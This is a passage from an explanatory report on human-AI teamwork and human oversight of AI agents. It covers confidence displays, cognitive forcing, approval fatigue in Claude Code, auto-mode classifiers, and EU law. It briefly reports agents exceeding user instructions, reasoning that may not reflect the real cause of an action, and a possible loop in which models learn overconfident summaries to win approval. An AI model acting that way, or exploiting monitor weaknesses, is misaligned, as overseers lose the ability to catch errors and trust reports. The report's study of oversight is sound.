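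An explanation that doesn't make an answer easier to check can still make it sound better, which leads people to trust it more without good reason. This fits the beer reviews, which took participants only about 17 seconds each, so the highlights could save them little work. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), which reanalyses two earlier experiments, similarly finds that most of the potential value of explanations lies in helping people use information they already had.

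Explanations may also serve purposes other than accuracy. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) applies them to parole decisions and warns that judging human-AI teams by accuracy alone can encourage unfair decisions.

### Showing how confident the AI is

An AI that is right 66% of the time and reports 66% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, meaning its confidence matches its accuracy. But its confidence score doesn't help people decide which answers to accept. To help with that, the score needs to be higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

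Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measure this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A probability of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They asked 110 online participants to watch three-second animations of coloured dots and say which of four colours was the most common. In each of 100 rounds, participants answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, had the chance to change their own answer, and then learned the correct one. Each participant worked with one of five AIs.

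| AI's accuracy | Separation | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

On average, every group did better than both its AI and its own first answers, although the first group beat its AI by only one point. With the AI's accuracy held at 66%, better separation raised the final score by 11 points. People did as well with the AI in the last row as with the best of the other AIs, even though it was the least accurate.

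A rough calculation shows why. If the confidence score perfectly identified the AI's errors, a person could accept the right answers and judge the rest themselves. With the 66% AI, someone who is right 53% of the time would score about 84% (66 + 0.53 × 34). With the 55% AI, someone who is right 57% of the time would score about 81% (55 + 0.57 × 45). The weaker AI makes more errors, but the person knows which answers to replace.

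This is the strongest evidence here that what people see can matter more than how accurate the AI is, but it's only partly evidence about interfaces. A designer can display a confidence score and rescale it if it's generally too high, but rescaling doesn't change which answers score highest. Getting scores that better separate right answers from wrong ones usually requires changing the model. Participants also had 100 rounds with feedback to learn what the scores meant, and few people get such prompt feedback at work.

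### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this on 199 online participants, who had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal and choose a lower-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

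Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs: they decided first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
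| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection clearly reduced overreliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, which implies that accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72% to about 67%. People seem to have rejected more of both the good and the bad advice. Both designs produced augmentation but not synergy, since the AI alone would have scored 75%. When the AI was wrong, even people who had to reflect did much worse than people who had no AI.

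Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. They found the forcing designs more complex, and the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do with it when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction might therefore choose the one whose users miss the most AI errors.

The benefit may also depend on the user. Buçinca and colleagues compared people who enjoy demanding mental work with people who don't. Both groups became better at picking the ingredient to replace when the AI was wrong, but only the people who enjoy such work clearly improved at the harder task of also finding the best replacement.

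Later clinical data suggest that deciding first can also lead people to rely on AI too little. The doctors in Campagner and colleagues' data decided before seeing the AI's advice, and they overruled the more accurate AIs too often. Committing to an answer may protect people from an inaccurate AI but make them less likely to accept corrections from an accurate one. Forced reflection therefore makes most sense when people are at least as accurate as the AI on cases where the two disagree.

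Researchers have since applied the idea to the plans an AI writes before it starts a task. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which studies AI-assisted writing, describes the same trade-off: an interruption has to be large enough to make people think, but one that is too large adds mental effort and can make their work worse.

### Deciding which cases people see

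People have limited attention, and software can direct it to the cases where it is most likely to help. Jain and colleagues tried this with their fact-checking AI, which was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. Several people also checked each sentence without help, and their majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers used the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and the people's verdict on the other 280 sentences.

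| | Accuracy on the 280 sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| AI, with low-confidence sentences sent to people | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| The same, with quotations to help people | 84.5% | 91.3% |

This is synergy with an AI that was better than people overall, which few experiments achieve. It depended on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its errors, and on people being better than the AI on the cases that were hard for it. As with Zöller and colleagues' formula, nobody had to decide when to overrule the AI. The people's scores also combined several judgements, so the result doesn't show what a single reviewer would add.

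*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) found that the gain almost disappeared across a wider range of tasks. GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online participants answered questions on science, long texts, factual claims and deception. The AI alone scored 68.9%, and the best method of routing questions between people and the AI by confidence scored 69.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing could have reached about 78%. But the AI was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception tasks, its confidence predicted its errors no better than chance.

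Xu and colleagues also tried dividing each question into parts and giving people only the parts on which the AI was unsure. This helped with questions made up of independent facts, but it failed on deception, where participants had to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation. When the conversation was about gardening, for example, the software produced questions about gardening, so nobody was asked about the AI's behaviour. The way an interface divides a task affects what people think about, and in this case the division left out the judgement they were supposed to make.

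Software can also give advice selectively. Stanford's *Researchers develop AI approach with human decision-makers in mind* describes a simulated hiring experiment by Jann Spiess and Bryce McLaughlin, in which each participant made 25 decisions. People decided most accurately when the algorithm made recommendations only where they were likely to be unsure or wrong. They were less accurate with an ordinary predictive algorithm or with no algorithm.

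The best evidence from real work comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. It sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and gave the radiologists decision support, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains.

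*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group. False alarms did not rise significantly, and radiologists had 44.2% less reading to do. Most of that reduction follows from how the scans were routed. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% went to a single reader, so 100 women needed about 110 readings instead of 200.

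Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more of them is not always a benefit. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which appear between screenings and may have been missed. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no worse, and the 12% difference was not statistically significant.

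MASAI shows that radiologists with this system can find more cancers in less time than radiologists without it, so the system augments a whole screening service. The trial can't show synergy, because no group had the AI read alone. It also introduced the routing and the decision support together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the extra cancers found.

### Talking to a medical chatbot

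In all these experiments, the AI received the case directly. A member of the public who asks a chatbot about a symptom has to describe the case and then work out what the reply means for them.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), a study led from the University of Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios. They asked what condition might be responsible and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use.

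| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the scenario directly | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure, so there was no augmentation, let alone synergy.

The transcripts show that information was lost at several points. People often left out important details, and in a sample of 30 conversations, more than half began with an incomplete description. The models sometimes misunderstood, or gave different advice to people who described nearly the same symptoms. Even so, they mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds or more of the conversations. Many people then left it out of their answer, so at least as much was lost after the model named the condition as before. This may be because the model had also suggested wrong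 conditions and people couldn't tell which was right.

These losses suggest different remedies. A model could ask about missing symptoms before it offers a diagnosis, then briefly state the most urgent possibility and what to do about it. The actors who consulted AMIE gave it enough information for accurate diagnoses, but that study didn't test whether patients would understand a diagnosis and act on it.

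Developers can't rely on simulated patients to find these problems. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than real people, and their results did not predict where real people would fail. Newer models may ask better questions, but only a test with real users can show whether people now get the right answer.

### A better interface or a better model

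Few experiments vary both the interface and the model, so comparisons of their effects are rough. The table shows how much each single change affected final accuracy.

| Change | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add highlights to the AI's answer and confidence | Beer reviews | 89% | 88% |
| Force people to reflect | Meals | 56% | 57% |
| Route cases by confidence | Mixed questions | 68.9% | 69.3% |
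| Route cases by confidence | Fact-checking | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Add quotations for the people who get those cases | Fact-checking | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Improve separation from 0.50 to 0.99 | Coloured dots | 67% | 78% |
| Raise the AI's accuracy from 55% to 66%, with separation at 0.99 | Coloured dots | 78% | 78% |

Most interface changes moved accuracy by two percentage points or less. Small gains can still be valuable. In the fact-checking experiment, routing and quotations together raised accuracy to 91.3%, 3.6 points above the AI alone, which removed almost 30% of the AI's errors. But a new model with that accuracy would do as well without any people, and developers have often improved models by much more than 3.6 points.

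The exception is the coloured dots, where a more accurate AI brought no gain. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) also found that a more accurate AI does not always make a team more accurate. Its system switches between an AI that tends to agree with the person, to build trust, and one that corrects the person's likely errors. Each is less accurate than a standard AI, but teams using the pair were up to 9% more accurate than teams using the standard one. The danger is that a person who trusts an AI for agreeing with them has learned little about whether it is right.

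The Oxford study suggests that the interface matters most when people have trouble getting information into or out of a model. The models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, so a more knowledgeable model could add at most five points on that measure, while better communication could add 60 points.

When the AI can do a task alone, however, its accuracy limits how much any interface can add. Xu and colleagues left one set of factual questions out of their routing experiment because GPT-5-mini already answered 98.3% of them correctly, which left at most 1.7 percentage points to gain from cooperation.

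It is uncertain how far these results apply to ordinary work. Most come from people who did a short, unfamiliar task online for a few dollars. They had little reason to spend time checking, and their mistakes would not harm a patient or client. In the pooled experiments with generative AI, online workers like these gained less from AI than other participants did. Professionals may check more carefully, but they may also be more attached to their own opinions.

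Practice can change which interface is best. When Jain and colleagues returned to their pool of fact-checkers, who by then had more experience, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were without help. A one-hour trial with beginners could therefore lead an employer to choose an interface that makes experienced staff less accurate.

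AI errors were also far more common in the experiments than in many real jobs. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, about 30% of the animal facts and half of the prepared answers to factual questions. People have a reason to stay alert when they see an error every few minutes, but they may stop checking an AI that is wrong once in a thousand cases, even with an interface that worked in the laboratory.

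## Whether people at the controls stay in control

A radiologist checking an AI's answer has one scan to look at, but someone supervising an agent may have to follow hundreds of actions, nearly all harmless, and stop the one that would delete a database. The agent may also do the task better than the person could, so accuracy scores are a poor measure of whether anyone is still in control.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

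Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions that make "meaningful control" easier to test. They see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argue that a person can do this reliably only if all four conditions hold. The last two columns of the table suggest how an organisation could test each condition and how an interface could help.

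| Condition | What the overseer needs | A possible test | What an interface can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change what the system does, or its effects | Press "stop" in a trial and see what still goes through | A working stop, undo or override |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise the risk and know what would reduce it | Introduce a fault and ask what is wrong | A clear view of the system's state and of what each action would do |
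| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | Compare the first hour of a shift with the last | Fewer and better-timed demands on attention |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | Check whether anyone loses pay or time by stopping the system | Very little |

A stop button that isn't connected to anything gives the overseer only a "pseudo-option". An overseer can also meet the first three conditions and still do harm. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and deliberately overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly.

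The first three conditions are also their definition of moral responsibility. If they are right, a company that gives someone ten seconds to check a decision can't fairly blame that person for missing an error. Overseers seem to feel this too. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one.

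Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight. The five that concern the system's technical design affect only causal power and epistemic access. Self-control and intentions depend on things like training, exhaustion, motivation and the design of the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) gives interfaces a slightly larger role, suggesting that designers can encourage good intentions by making the work satisfying, though they may not be able to stop someone with a conflicting interest.

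Interfaces can harm self-control more than the list indicates. A program that interrupts someone a hundred times a day uses up the attention they need for oversight.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known argument that people can't supervise automation comes from Bainbridge (1983), who wrote about industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation*. She observed that designers often automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't automate. Licklider had noticed the same thing in the control systems of the 1950s.

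One of the leftover tasks is watching for rare faults. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An automatic alarm can detect faults instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

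Another problem is that the computer may be faster than the operator and take more into account, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should decide which results to accept. Bainbridge concluded that the operator monitoring the computer "has been given an impossible task".

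Taking over is difficult too. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over because of a sudden alarm, as the pilots of Air France 447 did, has no such time and may also be out of practice.

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for processes that can be stopped simply and cheaply. Where people have to monitor a computer's individual decisions, she wanted the computer to use a method and speed they could follow, even if this was less efficient. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it.

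Her argument is a strong reason not to rely on passive monitoring, but she did not measure how often operators missed faults. Coding agents also differ from her control rooms in that their users usually have too much to look at, while the operator of a steady plant has too little.

### How agents could weaken their own oversight

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi update Bainbridge's argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires.

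A person using an AI agent has several jobs at once. Suppose a manager asks an agent to merge two customer lists by lunchtime. The manager also has to approve the agent's commands, foresee their effects on other systems and judge whether the merged list is right. The deadline gives the manager a reason to rush these checks.

Second, the agent produces more reasoning, plans, commands and results than anyone can read, often spread across several programs. If it produced 60,000 words an hour, someone reading 250 words a minute would get through only a quarter, even without stopping to think. The written reasoning also may not reflect what led to the agent's action.

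Third, repeated requests for permission cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. People already tend to accept a machine's suggestions, and routine decisions encourage quick judgements. Mitchell and colleagues add that long use of AI may also weaken the skills people need to notice mistakes, but this claim needs separate evidence.

The last step is training. Developers often train models on human feedback, and some also judge agents by how often users approve their work. Suppose tired users approve a short, confident summary of an agent's work 95% of the time, and a summary of the same work that admits two untested assumptions 80% of the time. If developers reward approval, the model will learn to write the confident summary, even when the assumptions are wrong. The next users then have less reason to look closely, and their approvals become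 even less informative.

This last step is the most worrying, because it could make oversight worse without anyone intending it, but it is also the least well supported. Mitchell and colleagues call it a "potential" feedback loop. They cite related findings, such as users preferring models that flatter them, but they cite no case in which approval fatigue has changed an agent's training. Developers could break the loop by checking a sample of approved work before training on it.

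### A dangerous command among the prompts

The evidence of approval fatigue is much better. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

Measuring how carefully people review requests requires knowing which requests deserve a refusal. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users may also reject a sensible plan just to change a detail, so a rejection isn't proof of careful review.

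Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through the session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI system decides whether to block an action. The table is based on the published counts.

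| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have caught only six more commands than auto mode alone, raising the rate to 89.6%. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although even the early rate is very low.

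People might be more careful with their own code, where a mistake would affect them. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to welcome the result, since it makes the product and was about to reduce the number of interruptions. The published comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often either the testers or auto mode would have blocked a harmless one. But the gap is very large, and these factors may not account for all of it.

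Auto mode changes what is left for the person to do. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the system works roughly like this:

1. Safe actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, usually go ahead without a check.
2. For riskier actions, a fast filter looks at the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.
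3. If the filter objects, a slower check reasons about whether the user authorised the action.
4. If the action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

In an early test, the complete system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the system identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, someone who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) may not want the agent to overwrite the project's history.

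Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode and may have used each for different work.

The software developer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Users then face Bainbridge's problem, because someone who hasn't looked at a command for weeks must suddenly judge the most serious ones.

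### More automatic approval and more interruptions

People can also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for those with around ten sessions. A turn is the work Claude does between a user's message and the point where it stops.

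Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. Beginners approve each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. The experienced users' approach could be better supervision because it saves their attention for the moments that need it.

It could also be worse, because the number of interruptions doesn't show how many were needed. Suppose a beginner's agent goes wrong in ten of every 100 turns. The table compares two hypothetical cases for an experienced user.

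| | Beginner | Experienced, similar tasks | Experienced, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns that needed stopping | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Most that the user could have caught by interrupting | 50% | 90% | 30% |

Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. These users may also be interrupting for reasons other than preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). An interruption may also come too late. A user who sees an email go out can no longer prevent it, as they could have by refusing permission to send it.

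To settle the question, Anthropic would need to compare how many harmful actions each group let through on tasks of similar difficulty. It could also plant a harmless imitation of a dangerous action in sessions without approvals and see who steps in.

The agent can also initiate oversight. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster than users' interruptions as tasks got more complex. Such questions help only when the agent detects its own uncertainty, so they don't prevent confident mistakes. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

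### What developers check

Interviews and surveys suggest that developers supervise agents mainly to get the result they want. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers oversaw agents in four ways: setting limits before a task, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. They rarely watched agents work, perhaps partly because they split their work into small tasks that agents finished quickly.

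When reviewing the result, they relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the changes and explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

One developer released a feature in the programming language Go after less than a month of using the language. He had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". He could have rejected it and apparently wanted to get it right, but he may not have known enough to recognise a mistake. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since no one can follow everything an agent does. That is reasonable, but some shortcuts are much safer than others. A test written by the developer can catch an error that the developer didn't expect, whereas a plan only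 describes what the agent is expected to do.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that those who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. This matters because an agent can expose a password or delete data without leaving any trace in the finished code. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

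Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how much and how long people had used agents. A warning alone is unlikely to be enough, though these results don't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

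Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and did not use more safeguards to compensate. So the people who delegate the most may pay the least attention to approval requests. These are self-reports from volunteers, who may have understood "close review" differently.

The survey also helps explain the interruptions in Anthropic's data. Developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command as a reason. Someone who is good at keeping an agent on task can therefore still miss a dangerous action that would help finish the task.

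Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in each file, were less likely to wave through four types of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Careful people may also be more inclined to inspect diffs, so a designer would need to test whether showing a similar preview of an action's effects makes other people more careful.

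### Remedies and their evidence

Mitchell and colleagues want interfaces and workplaces designed around the limits of human attention. The table gives five of their proposals.

| Remedy | How it would work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment before seeing the advice | The user records a decision before the agent reveals its own | Buçinca and colleagues tested similar designs on meal choices, with less overreliance but little change in overall accuracy |
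| Batch review | The agent finishes a sensible unit of work, then shows all the changes together | Some surveyed developers say they want this, which doesn't show that they would catch more errors |
| Planted errors | The employer inserts known mistakes and responds when people miss them | Anthropic's experiment shows that they can measure attention, but not that they improve it |
| Rotation | People switch between tasks, or between working with and without AI | Mitchell and colleagues report no trial with agents |
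| Separated roles | The person who approves the work doesn't benefit from its approval | Mitchell and colleagues report no trial with agents |

Commitment works best for a single judgement, such as a diagnosis. It would be tedious before each of an agent's hundred commands, so a designer would have to reserve it for the few that are consequential. Batch review suits the way many developers want to work. In a small survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a system for adjusting how much freedom a coding agent has, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred to check in at key milestones. But a batch can be too large to understand, and reviewing actions afterwards is suitable only when the user can undo them.

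Planted errors would let an employer notice that someone needs a break before they miss a real one. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Employers could reduce this distrust by telling people straight afterwards which errors were planted. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a record of missed errors is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers might use to judge performance. People could also learn to spot the planted kind of error and overlook others.

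Rotation and separated roles target self-control and intentions, which an interface can do little about. They also take more resources. Someone working alone with a coding agent has nobody to rotate with and can't avoid benefiting when they approve the work.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Anthropic's usage data show that people adapt, but not that they adapt safely.

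The second objection is that better tools and explanations will be enough to keep people in control. The paper agrees that better tools are needed, but argues that people rarely study explanations in detail and that no screen can make up for exhaustion or a lack of expertise. The experiments on explanations support the claim that people rarely study them closely.

The third is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. The reply is that nobody has shown such reliability, that users with different needs will always disagree about what counts as a failure, and that training on users' preferences can't guarantee reliability if users prefer answers that discourage checking.

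Auto mode raises a harder objection. If another AI catches most of the dangerous commands that people approve, it may be better to stop asking people about individual commands than to make them more attentive. This is consistent with Mitchell and colleagues' recommendation of automatic checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, so the disagreement is about what does require it. Auto mode's typical mistake was to misread what the user had agreed to, which only the user knows.

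### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Agents and chatbots will probably create more jobs reviewing AI conversations after they happen. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who did this for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymous conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved.

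The tutors had plenty of freedom and found the workload manageable, but they called the task "boring" and "like a chore", and they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. They mentioned the task less and less in their weekly meetings.

In week nine, the researchers added six features based on what the tutors had told them.

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing which conversations to read | Tutors could concentrate on the interesting ones, though the work was still repetitive |
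| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Tutors valued the sense of community |
| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Useful, but tutors wanted them sooner and more often |
| Saving a conversation for later | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to bring hard cases to colleagues |
| Messages to students | Some tutors felt they could intervene more directly, but students couldn't reply |
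| One update to the assistant based on the tutors' feedback | Tutors saw that they could have an effect, but still doubted that their continuing work mattered |

The assistant changed only once, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before letting it affect students. A better interface couldn't remove this limit on the tutors' influence. They lacked what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, which made it harder for them to stay motivated.

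The tutors also had no shared standard. One realised they had criticised the assistant for something in one conversation and for the opposite in another. An interface can show overseers where they disagree, but someone in charge has to set the standard, such as whether the assistant should give a struggling student a hint or the answer. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether an overseer has missed an error.

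The study had only eight participants, who used the new features for about three weeks near the end of term, when their other work was probably increasing. It measured how the work felt to the tutors, but not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. A more enjoyable interface might keep people attentive, but it might also draw them to the entertaining conversations and away from the harmful ones.

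### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants or grade students. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
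- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- intervene or stop the system.

These requirements mostly concern epistemic access and causal power. Automation bias also affects self-control, but being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew about the risks were no more careful. Article 14 mainly requires the system's supplier to make oversight possible, while Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

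These rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. Under the "digital omnibus" amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Coding agents are usually not high-risk systems, so Article 14 does not protect most of the people in the studies of approval fatigue.

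Many policies allow governments to use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it or has the final say. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) objects to relying on this condition. If people can't correct the algorithm, the condition makes a harmful system look acceptable and reduces scrutiny of it, without fixing anything. Sterz and colleagues report that Green wants evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before a law relies on them to do it.

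Green's objection is strongest against a rule that requires only a person's signature. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. Sterz and colleagues point to studies in which operators did catch automated errors, so whether people stay in control will vary from one system to another. Much depends on what regulators accept as proof of effective oversight. A trial with planted errors, run at the speed and length of a normal shift, would begin to answer Green's objection, but a description of the override button would not.

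### Maven and the strike on Minab

The AI Act does not cover military systems, where the same questions can be a matter of life and death. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the US military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab.

The cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). In Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

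Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. People may have had longer than that to decide on each target, because many could have worked at once and prepared some targets long before. A human's final decision shows at most that someone had the power to refuse, which is not enough to establish meaningful control.

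The reported causes would also call for different remedies. If the targeting display showed an old image without its date, a better interface might have shown the officer the date. If the officer saw a warning but had no time to follow it up, the pace of the operation was the problem. If commanders saw the warning and dismissed it, a clearer screen might not have helped. Telling these causes apart would require the Pentagon to publish what the people who approved the strike saw, how long they had, and what happened to the warnings.

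## Whether users keep the skills that control requires

Someone with the time and authority to overrule an AI still has to recognise when it is wrong. Suppose an AI reads 100 scans and gets 90 right. A radiologist who checks them corrects six of the ten errors and wrongly changes two of the right answers, so together they get 94. After some years of mostly agreeing with the AI, the radiologist is out of practice and corrects only two errors, while still wrongly changing two right answers. Together they now get 90, the same as the AI alone, so the hospital no longer has an accuracy reason to keep the radiologist. If a new scanner later causes the AI to make more mistakes, the hospital may have nobody left who can recognise them.

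People can lack a skill for different reasons. An experienced doctor may lose a skill through lack of practice. A trainee may never learn it because the AI did the exercises that would have taught it. A driver with an automatic gearbox may not need to know how to change gear.

Researchers can detect skill loss by comparing the same people's unaided work before and after they start using AI. They can find out whether AI stops people from learning a skill by giving AI to only some learners, then testing everyone without it. Neither method shows whether people still need the skill, which depends on who has to act when the AI fails.

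### Pupils with two chatbots

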